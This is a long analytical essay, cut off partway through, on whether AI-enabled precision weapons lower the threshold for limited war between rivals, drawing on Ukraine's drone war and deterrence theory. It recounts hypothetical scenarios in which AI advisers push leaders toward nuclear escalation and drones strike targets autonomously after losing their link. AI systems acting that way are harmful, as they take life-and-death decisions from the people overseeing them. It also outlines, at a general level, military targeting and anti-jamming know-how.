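# Does precise AI-enabled force make limited war between rivals more likely?

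## What it means to lower the threshold for limited war

A limited war is a war between states in which both sides restrict their aims, targets or weapons. The textbook case is Korea in the early 1950s, where American and Chinese troops fought each other for more than two years, but the United States did not carry the war into China or use nuclear weapons. Armed forces now have cheap, accurate, uncrewed weapons, and artificial intelligence (AI) is improving them. Analysts disagree about whether such weapons make limited war between rivals more likely, and part of the disagreement is over what the terms mean.

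Suppose a government wants to destroy a fuel depot 150 kilometres inside a rival's territory. It could send a pair of crewed strike aircraft, with fighter escorts, refuelling tankers and a rescue team on standby. If the rival shoots one down, the crew may be killed, or captured and shown on television. The government could instead launch a few Hornets, one-way attack drones made by the American company Perennial Autonomy and used in large numbers by Ukraine. A Hornet costs $10,000 to $11,000, according to The Insider's *General AI*, and has a range of more than 200 kilometres, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*. If every drone fails, the government loses tens of thousands of dollars but no people.

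An attacker that doesn't have to risk a crew might strike over a provocation that would never have justified risking one. The rival, with no bodies or prisoners to argue over, might then respond more mildly, though it might not, since its depot burned either way. People who say that AI "lowers the threshold for war" are sometimes referring to the attacker's decision to strike, sometimes to the risk of escalation afterward, and often to both.

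### The vocabulary

The threshold for force is the level of provocation or expected gain at which leaders choose to use it. Lowering the threshold makes force acceptable to them in more situations. Onset is the decision to begin using force, and researchers measure it by counting how often states do so. Escalation occurs when fighting that has already begun becomes more intense, spreads to a wider area or takes a more severe form. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) advises officers to assess the risk of escalation by considering both the probability that an enemy will respond with more force or on a new front and the consequence if it does.

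The gray zone is coercion that goes beyond ordinary diplomacy but stops short of open fighting. The US National Intelligence Council's *Conflict in the Gray Zone* (2024) places it below armed conflict and outside "historically legitimate statecraft", and predicts that such acts will become more frequent and more damaging through 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* sets the upper limit at whatever would legally or politically compel a military response, so the limit depends on the victim. An unclaimed attack by an unmarked drone that sets fire to a depot is a gray-zone act if the rival lets it pass and the start of a war if the rival responds with force.

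Cold War strategists pictured escalation as a ladder, with threats and minor clashes on the low rungs and nuclear war at the top, but one ladder is probably not enough. *Escalation Space and Assumptions about Enemy Motivations* (Jones, 1980), a RAND paper, uses several, including ladders for the powers' declared policies, the weapons used and the targets attacked. A small drone that hits a presidential palace is near the bottom of the weapons ladder and near the top of the targets ladder, and the two governments may judge the attack by different ladders.

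States also escalate for different reasons. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer divide escalation into the usual three kinds. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, as when the rival responds to the burned depot by bombing the attacker's airfields. It is inadvertent when a state means its act but does not foresee that the act will cross the other side's line. This could happen if the depot, unknown to the attacker, also supplied launchers for nuclear missiles, which is plausible because Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads. Escalation is accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act, such as a drone veering into an apartment block.

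Worries about AI focus on inadvertent or accidental war, caused by machines that err or rush their users. History gives some reason to pay more attention to deliberate decisions, because few wars have broken out without policymakers authorising them (CNAS 2024). If that pattern holds, cheap, precise weapons will have their main effect through what leaders decide to do with them. But the pattern comes from slower crises, and Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that AI may shorten the time leaders have to decide.

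### Three quantities

The argument depends on three separate quantities: how often states use force, how destructive each use is, and how likely each use is to grow into a larger war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, similarly break down the danger that small wars draw in great powers. They multiply the rate of small wars by the chances that great powers get involved, that their involvement escalates, and that efforts to calm things down fail. They judge whether AI raises or lowers each term but do not try to estimate by how much.

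A shorter version will do for rivals who trade strikes. If *n* is the number of strikes a year and *p* the chance that any one of them sets off a larger war, then, as long as *p* is small, the two can expect about *n* × *p* larger wars a year. Say they exchange two crewed raids a year, each with a 5% chance of escalating. That comes to 0.1, or one larger war a decade. Now drones arrive, the number of strikes rises to ten, and the chance for each falls to 2%. The threshold for force has dropped, and each use of force is less than half as dangerous as before. The expected number of larger wars has nonetheless doubled, to one every five years. Had the chance per strike fallen to 1%, the two changes would have cancelled out. (The figures are invented; the point is that *p* has to fall by as large a factor as *n* rises.)

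So "AI lowers the threshold" can be true of how often states use force but false of how readily each use escalates. Evidence that drone strikes seldom escalate does not show that drones make rivals safer, nor does evidence that drones make strikes more common show that they make major war more likely.

The average chance of escalation per strike, *p*, can also fall without any strike becoming safer. Suppose the two original raids each keep their 5% chance of escalation, and the eight new strikes are minor ones, over quarrels nobody used to think worth risking a pilot for, with a 0.5% chance each. The average falls from 5% to 1.4%, but the expected number of escalations per year rises from 0.1 to 0.14. This could produce a statistic showing that drone strikes escalate less often than air raids.

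Precise, cheap weapons can also make a war either less or more destructive. An accurate weapon can use less explosive and miss less often, so each strike may kill fewer people. But cheap weapons come in large numbers, and many small strikes can add up to a very destructive war. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that the country's battlefield software, Delta, collected 820,000 reports of engagements in the year to mid-2026, almost 240,000 of them against Russian personnel.

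Precise conventional weapons might also raise or lower the threshold at which a nuclear power would use a nuclear weapon. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, note that such weapons give leaders options short of nuclear use in a crisis. But they warn that widespread sensors, AI that sifts the data and accurate missiles could together endanger the mobile launchers that a state relies on to retaliate. They also mention the stability-instability paradox, the claim that secure nuclear deterrence makes smaller conflicts more likely.

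### Precision that needs no AI

Much of what is called AI-enabled precision is older technology. A laser-guided bomb steers toward a laser spot that someone holds on the target, and a satellite-guided bomb flies to a set of coordinates. Neither has to recognise anything, and neither does a drone on a pre-programmed route. A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass in September 2026 said that most of the drones Ukraine sends into Russia fly such routes.

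In remote piloting, a person watches the drone's video and steers, so the accuracy comes from the pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says that drones make over 95% of battlefield strikes, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Most of that figure is not evidence about AI. Some Ukrainian units most often get around radio jamming without AI, by using drones that unspool a long fibre-optic cable to carry the pilot's commands. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

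All these methods depend on something outside the weapon: known coordinates, a satellite signal, a laser operator, or a link to a pilot. AI-enabled precision is accuracy gained from using machine learning to find, choose or home in on targets, and it is useful mostly where one of those supports is missing. The best current evidence on how well it works comes from Ukraine, but that is a large war already under way, so the evidence cannot show whether having these tools makes a government more willing to start a conflict.

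### What AI does in Ukraine in 2026

Ukraine's Delta system helps find targets by gathering drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images onto one shared map. It carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and its built-in AI platform, Avengers, marks enemy objects in streams from the battlefield. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes the view from an underground command post. Green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces, and orange frames appeared where the two were hard to tell apart. Then a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the position, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes, though the first one missed.

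In October 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that the software correctly identified about 70% of unique pieces of equipment, in 2.2 seconds on average. A failure rate of about 30% is high, though a person can check the image before anyone fires. The figure covers equipment, not people, and does not measure how often the software flags something harmless. Such errors matter a great deal in a border crisis, where most vehicles on the road are civilian. Russian crews have begun to paint vehicles in zebra stripes to confuse the recognition models. NATO researchers have adapted a model of bird migration to map Russian movements. As of June 2026, the migration model was still being integrated into Delta and was not yet in front-line use, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026).

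The Hornet's software does some target ranking in flight. It compares the camera image with reference pictures, picks up details such as size, tracks, black military number plates and the painted letters V and Z, works out which target matters most and proposes it to the operator to confirm. AI ranking is less advanced at headquarters. Ukraine's defence ministry has built an assistant called SPECTR that answers commanders' questions using Delta's data, but in late August 2026 commanders had yet to test it. The usual measure is speed. An officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from reporting an enemy position to firing the first artillery round had dropped from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Most of that gain could come from replacing a chain of radio calls with a shared map, without any machine learning.

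Accuracy is harder to judge, since there is no correct ranking to check a priority list against. Chernavskikh and Palayer worry that a recommendation whose reasons nobody can inspect may push a commander toward acting. In a war already under way, that push wastes ammunition and sometimes kills the wrong people. Between two rivals who are not yet fighting, it would directly affect whether war starts.

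AI has changed the fighting most by guiding weapons in their last seconds. A jammer is strongest close to the vehicle it protects, so a hand-flown drone tends to lose its picture just before impact. In the defence ministry's account of its longer-range strikes, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), an operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map. If satellite navigation fails, software works out the drone's position by matching roads, rivers and terrain against stored satellite images. Over the target area, the onboard computer takes control, searches the video for shapes it has learned, puts a tracking marker on a match and steers the drone into its dive. The Hornet locks on at 300 to 500 metres, and within that distance most vehicle-mounted jammers no longer help.

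How much AI improves a drone's hit rate depends on the pilot and on jamming. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying small first-person-view drones by hand hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming. The official expected about 80% with AI, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Breaking Defense (2025), drawing on the work of Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reported that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. That multiplier must describe poor pilots or heavy jamming, since tripling a 40% hit rate would exceed 100%. For a good pilot, AI comes closer to doubling the hit rate, and with a clear signal or a cable it may not improve it at all. Where AI does raise the hit rate, an attacker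 needs fewer drones. Each hit takes an average of five drones at a 20% hit rate and fewer than one and a half at 70%.

Pilots' accounts of AI guidance vary. One, describing a strike at 20 kilometres on what looked like a Russian tank, told Reuters, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it" (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). Another, quoted by Euromaidan Press, called the technology "raw, unfinished" and poor against vehicles moving over rough ground. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, but that judgment has become dated. AI guidance spread through short-range drones during 2025 and through longer-range ones in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. A defence source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026,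 most with AI guidance. Varenikova (2026) reports dozens of AI-assisted interceptions of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones since the previous November.

Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 3,300 a month, and Delta recorded 200,218 drone hits in June 2026. Even if every Hornet hit its target, Hornets would account for under 2% of that total. Including short-range drones with AI guidance would raise the share, but nobody has made public by how much.

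Sources disagree about how much a human still decides. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, citing CSIS, reports that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and attacks targets by itself. That is hard to reconcile with The Insider's August 2026 description of the Hornet, a drone that picks and attacks a target on its own if it loses its link, although a person has chosen the area. If such a drone hit a rival's barracks, it could matter to the rival whether a person had chosen that target or the drone had lost its signal nearby.

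**Coordinating many weapons.** This is the least mature of the four, and the word "swarm" overstates its progress. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticises the use of the word for any large Shahed attack. *AI-driven army*, from Ukraine's defence ministry, lists true swarms, whose members act as one system, among the ministry's pilot projects. Units do have software that lets one operator manage a group of drones. In the version described in the ministry's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), the operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there one after another without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them and takes manual control of each for the final minutes. The drones carry cargo, and one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

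Strike versions also exist. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, helping to decide which drone is best placed to continue while a person confirms the target. Their firm sells the software, and "supported" could mean anything from route planning to a coordinated attack. They give no hit rate. Despite their commercial interest, they warn that autonomy cannot make up for bad intelligence and can speed up its consequences.

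## The stability-instability paradox and its two readings

Ukraine and Russia were already fighting when AI guidance arrived. The rivals whose restraint matters most are nuclear-armed and mostly not fighting each other: India and Pakistan, China and the United States, Russia and NATO. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about how nuclear weapons affect limited wars. Their best-known answer is the stability-instability paradox, which holds that two states able to destroy each other become less likely to fight a total war and more likely to fight a limited one.

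The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart had the core of the idea by 1954. He wrote that insofar as the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it made limited war through "widespread local aggression" more likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the idea its standard form in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. His version requires that neither side can disarm the other by striking first, "and both know it". Each side must therefore have a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to strike back.

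Two recent articles quote different halves of the sentence in which Snyder stated the consequence. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional force in nuclear crises, quotes the half in which the rivals become "less inhibited about initiating conventional war". Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, quotes the half in which they become less inhibited about using nuclear weapons in a limited way. Snyder meant both, which is easy to forget when people use the paradox to explain a border raid.

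Other theorists accepted this logic but disagreed about how far to trust it. Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that weapons that deter nuclear war might bring a "spate of smaller wars". By 1981 he was more confident that such wars would stay small. Robert Jervis agreed in 1984 that stability at the nuclear level should reduce stability at lower levels of violence. But he wrote that this effect, "although not trivial, is not so powerful", because in practice governments lack the information and control to be sure that a small war will stay small.

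### Small wars that are safe, and small wars that work because they are not

The paradox is about whether a small war starts, and it leaves open what happens once one has begun. In 2017, Christopher Watterson sorted the literature into two readings that differ on that question.

On the red-line reading, both sides know that neither would cross the line into nuclear war, so they can fight below it without much fear. The purpose of a raid on a rival's fuel depot is then to destroy fuel. The rival might retaliate in kind, but the chance of the exchange ending in nuclear war is negligible, and the side with the stronger local forces will probably win. Johnson calls this the dominant reading among scholars and policymakers.

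On the brinkmanship reading, small wars always carry some danger of nuclear escalation, and the raid matters because it could get out of control. Neither side plans a nuclear war over a depot, but each exchange adds some chance of one through a misread radar track, a panicking commander or a strike on the wrong target. The attacker is betting that the rival will want to stop first. The outcome depends on resolve, meaning how much of that shared risk each side will bear before giving way.

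The two readings also differ on which state is more likely to start a small war. If conventional war is unlikely to turn nuclear, a state with the weaker army has little reason to pick a fight, because its nuclear weapons no longer deter the stronger side from a conventional reply. If escalation is a real risk, the weaker state can use that risk to deter such a reply. Kapur (2005) argues in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that the paradox fits the violence between the Americans and the Soviets but does not explain the violence between India and Pakistan, where Pakistan has the weaker army.

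Watterson holds that the two readings exclude each other. Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats them as two of four kinds of crisis, each of which fits different circumstances. That seems the safer view. But two governments in the same crisis can hold different readings, and the one that believes in a firm line between conventional and nuclear war may not notice that the other is risking nuclear escalation.

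Snyder doesn't fit neatly into either reading. His 1965 essay lists lower-level events that might upset the nuclear balance, including losing a limited conventional war and suffering a limited nuclear strike. He warned that any of these could make the consequences of not striking first much worse.

### Why a safer car does not make a safer game

Thomas Schelling, an economist and game theorist, supplied the mechanism behind the brinkmanship reading. A state with a vulnerable population cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. It can, however, create a chance of a war neither side wants and let the other side worry about it. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The usual example is the Western garrison in West Berlin, which could not have stopped a Soviet attack but would have made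 it very hard for an attack to stay local. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes the pressure as coming from "steps that raise the risk that events will go out of control". Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, examine where the chance comes from and count both accidents and leaders' self-control as sources.

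In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and whoever swerves first loses. Jervis argued that better brakes do not make the game safer, because drivers who want to frighten each other will drive faster until they are as frightening as before. Johnson applies this argument to AI in nuclear warning and command systems, but it also applies to weapons. If a precise drone makes a raid less alarming, a government that wants to alarm its rival will send more drones or pick a more sensitive target.

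The brake analogy has a limit, since better brakes do help someone who is only driving to work. Similarly, a government that only wants to destroy a depot, not to frighten anyone, is safer with a weapon that misses the apartment block next door. Whether precision lowers the danger therefore depends partly on the purpose of the strike, which the rival has to guess from the damage.

### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

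Military strength plays almost no role in standard models of brinkmanship, where two sides raise the risk until one gives up. Leaders in real crises have often faced a trade-off, because using more force improves their odds on the battlefield but also makes the fighting more likely to get out of hand. Powell (2015) builds this trade-off into a brinkmanship model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*.

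The model has a challenger, who wants to change the status quo, and a defender. The challenger chooses how much force to bring, which fixes *w*, the chance of winning the conventional fight. The defender then chooses how *r*, the chance that the fight turns nuclear, depends on that force. In the appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), Peter Schram, a critic of the model, suggests picturing the defender raising the alert level of its nuclear forces during a war.

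Powell's main result is that the challenger brings less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. The intuition is that a resolute defender will probably stand and fight, so the challenger would have to bear the risk that comes with a large operation.

A weapon that delivers the same power at less risk changes this calculation. In a simplified example with invented numbers and a defender who does not react, the prize is worth 1 to the challenger and a nuclear war is worth −100. The risk of nuclear war, *r*, grows with the square of the chance of winning, *w*, so *r* = *k* × *w*², where *k* measures how dangerous the weapon is to use. The challenger chooses *w* to maximize *w* − 100*r*, which gives *w* = 1/(200*k*).

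With *k* at 0.02, the challenger uses enough force for a 25% chance of winning and runs a 0.125% risk of nuclear war. If a new weapon cuts *k* in half, the same operation would carry half the risk, but the challenger now uses enough force for a 50% chance of winning, which doubles the original risk to 0.25%. Further cuts in *k* keep raising the risk until the challenger is certain to win. Beyond that point it has no reason to use more force, so the risk starts to fall. In this example, *k* has to drop to one-sixteenth of its original value before the risk is back down to 0.125%.

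The result is an algebraic version of Jervis's point about brakes, and it holds even though the challenger wants only the prize and isn't trying to frighten anyone. It depends on the assumption that risk climbs faster than the chance of winning. If most of the danger came from fighting at all, however little, a safer weapon would cut the risk for a state that was going to fight anyway, but it would also draw in states that had stayed out.

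Either way, the frequency, scale and danger of strikes are linked, because rivals have a reason to strike more often or harder when each strike becomes less dangerous.

Powell also finds that a sharper trade-off, in which each extra bit of force adds a lot of risk, makes highly violent conflict less likely and less violent conflict more likely. A gentler trade-off should therefore make skirmishes less likely and serious conventional fighting more likely, because a challenger who can safely use a lot of force has no reason to use only a little. This casts doubt on the expectation that AI will lead to many small raids.

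That applies to a weapon that makes force safer at every scale. One-way drones probably make mainly small operations safer. Burning a depot with a few Hornets may be much less risky than doing it with crewed aircraft, while invading the province around it is about as risky as ever. If so, raids become more attractive relative to the other options, and small attacks become more likely again. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how large an operation AI-enabled precision can make safer, and Powell's model cannot settle that.

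### Does AI offer the same power for less risk?

*Threading the Needle* argues that a state can coerce a nuclear rival with conventional force only if it has an operation strong enough to inflict a defeat but limited enough to keep the danger tolerable. It also needs a second-strike force strong enough to make the rival's threat to go nuclear over a small loss hard to believe. The state can limit where the operation happens, what it hits, how many forces it uses and how long it lasts. These limits leave fewer openings for accidents and signal that the attacker's aims are modest. Inflicting a defeat within all four limits is difficult, and the article concludes that such opportunities should be rare.

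Drones with AI guidance probably relax two of these limits. If a hit takes one or two drones instead of five, as the Ukrainian hit rates suggest, a raid can achieve the same effect with fewer drones and perhaps in less time. The gain on targets is less clear. Software that recognises a launcher can help a drone avoid it as well as hit it, but a drone that has lost its link and chooses its own target may hit the one thing its operators meant to spare. A range of 200 kilometres also makes it easier to ignore the limit on where the fighting happens. On balance, AI may make it easier to carry out small operations that are effective but stay limited, though nobody has measured this.

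If precise weapons reduce the danger of escalation, a state that relied on that danger to keep out a stronger neighbour will want to restore it. It can adopt a nuclear posture that threatens early use, or mix nuclear and conventional forces on the same bases and command networks, so that even a careful strike might hit something nuclear. In Powell's model the defender can do this at will. Schram objects that in practice a government could bluff about how risky its arrangements are, which is easier than making them risky. The objection is fair, but moving launchers next to ammunition dumps would actually raise the risk. An attacker's safer weapon could therefore lead the defender to adopt a more dangerous nuclear posture than before.

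Schram's larger disagreement with Powell is over whether more force always means more risk. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, makes the danger depend on how long the fighting lasts. At any moment a war can end by a nuclear accident, at a rate *h*, or by one side winning conventionally. If *w* is now the defender's chance of winning, the conventional ending arrives at a rate of *a*/(*w*(1 − *w*)), where *a* is a constant. That rate is slowest when the sides are evenly matched. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is therefore

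*h* / (*h* + *a*/(*w*(1 − *w*))).

With Schram's illustrative values, *h* = 0.04 and *a* = 0.1, an even fight has about a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with about 3.5% for a fight that one side has a 90% chance of winning. Overwhelming force can therefore be the cautious choice. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to encircle Budapest in 1956 and put down the uprising in eight days, when restraint might have seemed wiser.

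In this model, AI could make limited war either safer or more dangerous. A state that alone has precise, fast weapons might win quickly and run little risk. Two states that both have cheap drones may fight for years, as Russia and Ukraine have, and a long, even war is the dangerous kind. Automated launch decisions also raise *h* directly. The model is weakest on speed. Schram treats a fast war as a safe war and leaves to future research the possibility that rapid decisions themselves cause escalation, which is what most worries people about AI.

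### Johnson's two wars over Taiwan

In a 2024 article, Johnson argues that the red-line reading will fail in "AI-enabled warfare". In Johnson's account, AI gives leaders less time to think, makes battle more confusing, and adds new ways for people and machines to misunderstand each other. Johnson therefore expects small wars to escalate toward nuclear use without anyone intending it, as the brinkmanship reading implies. The evidence offered is two short pieces of fiction, both set around Taiwan in 2030.

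The "flash war" scenario begins when a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese surveillance vessel and sinks it. The American and Chinese governments have both rushed AI advisers into service, the Americans before testing was complete. The American system detects Chinese mobile nuclear launchers moving and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends an autonomous bomber through the Taiwan Strait. The Chinese system detects a surge in American military communications, infers that an attack is coming, and recommends a limited conventional strike on targets such as Guam. Chinese leaders agree within five minutes. The American system then recommends a limited nuclear response, 85 minutes after the collision, and the exchange that follows kills millions.

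In Johnson's story, people approve the strikes and neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. The danger comes from leaders who follow the AI's advice. That fits the record, since policymakers authorise nearly all wars, but the outcome depends heavily on the story's assumptions. The American system was built to advise on matters such as logistics and energy, and Johnson stipulates at the outset that both countries have put AI into their nuclear command networks. The story would end if a president waited an hour, and Johnson concedes in a footnote that commanders might buy time and avert the disaster.

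The other story starts with a full Chinese invasion. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers autonomously attack and cripple an American carrier. Washington sends a B-21 bomber to hit the naval base on Hainan island that houses China's nuclear missile submarines. Beijing takes this as an attack on its deterrent, strikes American bases in Japan and Guam, and sets off a nuclear device at high altitude off Hawaii to knock out electronics.

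This scenario does not test the paradox, because the paradox is about small conflicts and an invasion of Taiwan is a large one. AI's distinctive contribution is the drones' unsupervised attack on the carrier, but the war turns nuclear because of the bombing of a submarine base, which a crewed bomber with 1980s munitions could have carried out. The drones still matter because Beijing would find it very hard to explain away a crippled carrier that no Chinese officer chose to attack.

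Johnson says that the scenarios illustrate rather than predict, and admits that fiction of this kind uses hypotheses no evidence could refute. The article also says that it "finds support" for the brinkmanship reading, but the stories cannot provide that support because Johnson wrote them to contain the mechanism. They can show that the mechanism is coherent and where it could break, such as when a leader waits or a drone has orders to do nothing if it loses its link. Estimating how often real governments would take each step requires evidence from wargames and history.

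Johnson has a reasonable excuse for the method. There has been no AI-enabled war between nuclear powers to study, and scholars who work from cases rely heavily on two rivalries, one between the United States and the Soviet Union and the other between India and Pakistan.

### Park's strategic ceiling

Junyong Park, a South Korean army officer and researcher, studies real wars and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, examines three conflicts of 2025: Israel's war with Iran, the May fighting between India and Pakistan, and the war in Ukraine. Park argues that in all three, nuclear weapons set a "strategic ceiling" on the violence, and leaders who trusted the ceiling felt free to fight under it. This matches the red-line reading, but Park adds that states use this freedom to pursue status and regional dominance as well as security.

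Iran and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons, so the ordinary paradox should not apply to them. Park extends it to them by pointing to the nuclear balance between the great powers behind each side. In this version, Washington and Moscow both hold back for fear of a direct clash, which leaves their clients able to fight long and brutal conventional wars. The extension is plausible for Ukraine, where NATO has sent weapons and kept its troops out. But it stretches the theory a long way, because almost all states have some tie to a nuclear power, and a constraint they share cannot explain why some fight and others do not.

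Writing about India and Pakistan, Park argues that precision munitions and real-time intelligence let leaders believe they can "dial in" exactly the pain they need without losing control of escalation. Leaders also believe, because of nuclear weapons, that the worst cannot happen, and the two beliefs together would lower the threshold for force more than either alone. Park discusses precision munitions and drones, not AI, but AI that is expected to bring fewer misses and fewer dead civilians should strengthen leaders' belief that they can control escalation, even if it doesn't improve their actual control.

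Johnson recalls that enthusiasts for a "revolution in military affairs" held similar beliefs in the 1990s. They expected better sensors and guided bombs to make war more controllable and so less risky.

Park gives little evidence that the leaders of 2025 thought this way. The notes cite almost entirely works of theory, and the source for the effect of precision is Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004). A claim about what leaders believed should rest on their own words, or at least on accounts from people who were present.

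Park's account of the May fighting also switches readings partway through. Park describes both governments as "certain" that the ceiling would prevent a full-scale invasion, then says "nuclear anxiety" drove them to accept outside mediation. Leaders who were certain would have had little to be anxious about, so the anxiety belongs to the brinkmanship reading.

The larger problem is that all three cases are wars that happened. To show that a nuclear ceiling, or precision under it, makes leaders more willing to fight, a study also needs rivals who had the same ceiling and weapons but stayed at peace, and rivals who had neither but fought. Suppose that in 2025, 20 pairs of rivals had both and three of them fought, while another 20 pairs had neither and three of them also fought. The ceiling would then explain nothing, but a study of the first three wars would look exactly like Park's. Statistical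 studies of rival states are designed to make this comparison, though most predate these weapons.

### When AI weakens the top half

Both readings assume Snyder's condition that each side has a second-strike force and both know it. AI may be undermining this condition, as Trinkunas and Lin warned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, explains how this might happen and why it might not.

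Most nuclear states protect their weapons by moving them. On land, drones could watch for mobile launchers around the clock, and algorithms could merge their video with other intelligence quickly enough to follow a launcher almost in real time. At sea, sensors laid in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect each submarine that passes. The US Navy's research office has used machine learning to try to outperform human trackers. A government that expects to lose its launchers early in a crisis has a reason to use them before that happens.

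On the other side of the debate, the article points out that many of the alarming scenarios assume armed forces will behave foolishly. Commanders want systems that work, and they test them. Leaders dislike giving up the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States committed itself in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on human control over nuclear weapons. But as the article admits, there is little evidence about what armed forces will actually do. These reassurances also apply mainly to AI in nuclear command. They are much less reassuring about a rival using AI to hunt for launchers, which would not be foolish.

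The article's thesis is that the surer a state is that its nuclear forces would survive, the less it will be tempted to automate warning or launch in dangerous ways. Combined with the tracking problem, this suggests a loop in which better tracking makes a government less sure of its forces and so more inclined to hand decisions to machines. Fear alone could start the loop. The article expects new technologies to pass through a period of hype in which people think them more effective than they are, so a government may lose faith in its submarines years before anyone can find them. Snyder's condition "and both know it" can therefore fail while the forces are still able to survive.

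By Snyder's logic, less stability at the nuclear level would make rivals more cautious, so they would fight fewer limited wars, but each would be more likely to escalate to nuclear war. In Powell's model, heavy conventional fighting decreases and low-level fighting increases. Schram finds fewer wars overall as nuclear accidents become more likely, but also that where neither side cares very much about the prize, the extra danger may make the defender unwilling to fight, and the challenger can then take it unopposed. All three expect large conventional wars to become rarer, but they disagree about low-level raids and seizures, the kind of force that cheap drones make easy.

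The erosion may also be uneven. *Threading the Needle* treats second-strike forces as stronger or weaker by degrees, and a country with good drones and software might be able to track a rival that cannot track it. That country would have precise weapons for small strikes and good reason to doubt that the rival would respond to one with nuclear weapons. The rival would have to judge whether each strike was really limited, because drones that search for a fuel depot can also search for a missile launcher, and the two searches are hard to tell apart from the ground.

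## How cheap, precise and deniable force changes the decision to attack

Cheap, precise, uncrewed weapons could make it easier for a government to decide to attack in five ways. They risk fewer of the attacker's own people, kill fewer bystanders, cost less and are easier to disown. They may also persuade leaders that they can control what happens after an attack.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues make the most direct case that AI will bring more wars. They focus on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets with little or no human control. Soldiers' deaths make a war unpopular at home, so a leader who can send machines instead faces less opposition to starting one. This reduces the backlash against invading a much weaker country. Between evenly matched powers, they expect more "low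 intensity" fighting, which could escalate into a larger conflict.

For the sake of argument, they assume that the weapons respect basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does. They call this assumption optimistic, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the effect comes from the attacker's losses rather than the victim's. Nor can engineers fix the problem by improving the software, since a more capable machine replaces more soldiers. Suppose an ordinary border war kills 1,000 people and breaks out once a decade, while an autonomous one kills 400 and breaks out three times a decade. Each autonomous war is more humane, and together they kill 1,200. (These numbers are invented.)

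The proposed remedy is to require a significant human presence on the battlefield. A government would then have to endanger its own soldiers to restrain itself, which a defence minister would probably struggle to justify to the soldiers' families.

The paper makes an argument but does not test whether states that own such weapons fight more often. The American political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known reason to doubt its central step, that cheaper war leads to more war.

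### Why cheaper war need not mean more war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that fighting is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. An explanation of war between rational governments therefore has to show why they failed to make such a deal, not just that one of them had a good chance of winning.

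Suppose states A and B dispute a strip of territory worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. If they fight, A wins the whole strip with probability *p* = 0.6, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, the fighting causes losses worth *a* to A and *b* to B, both 0.2. A can expect 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from a war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.4 of the strip. B can expect 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it prefers any deal that leaves A with less than 0.8. Both states therefore prefer a deal to war if A's share is between 0.4 and 0.8. These deals make up the bargaining range, which runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*.

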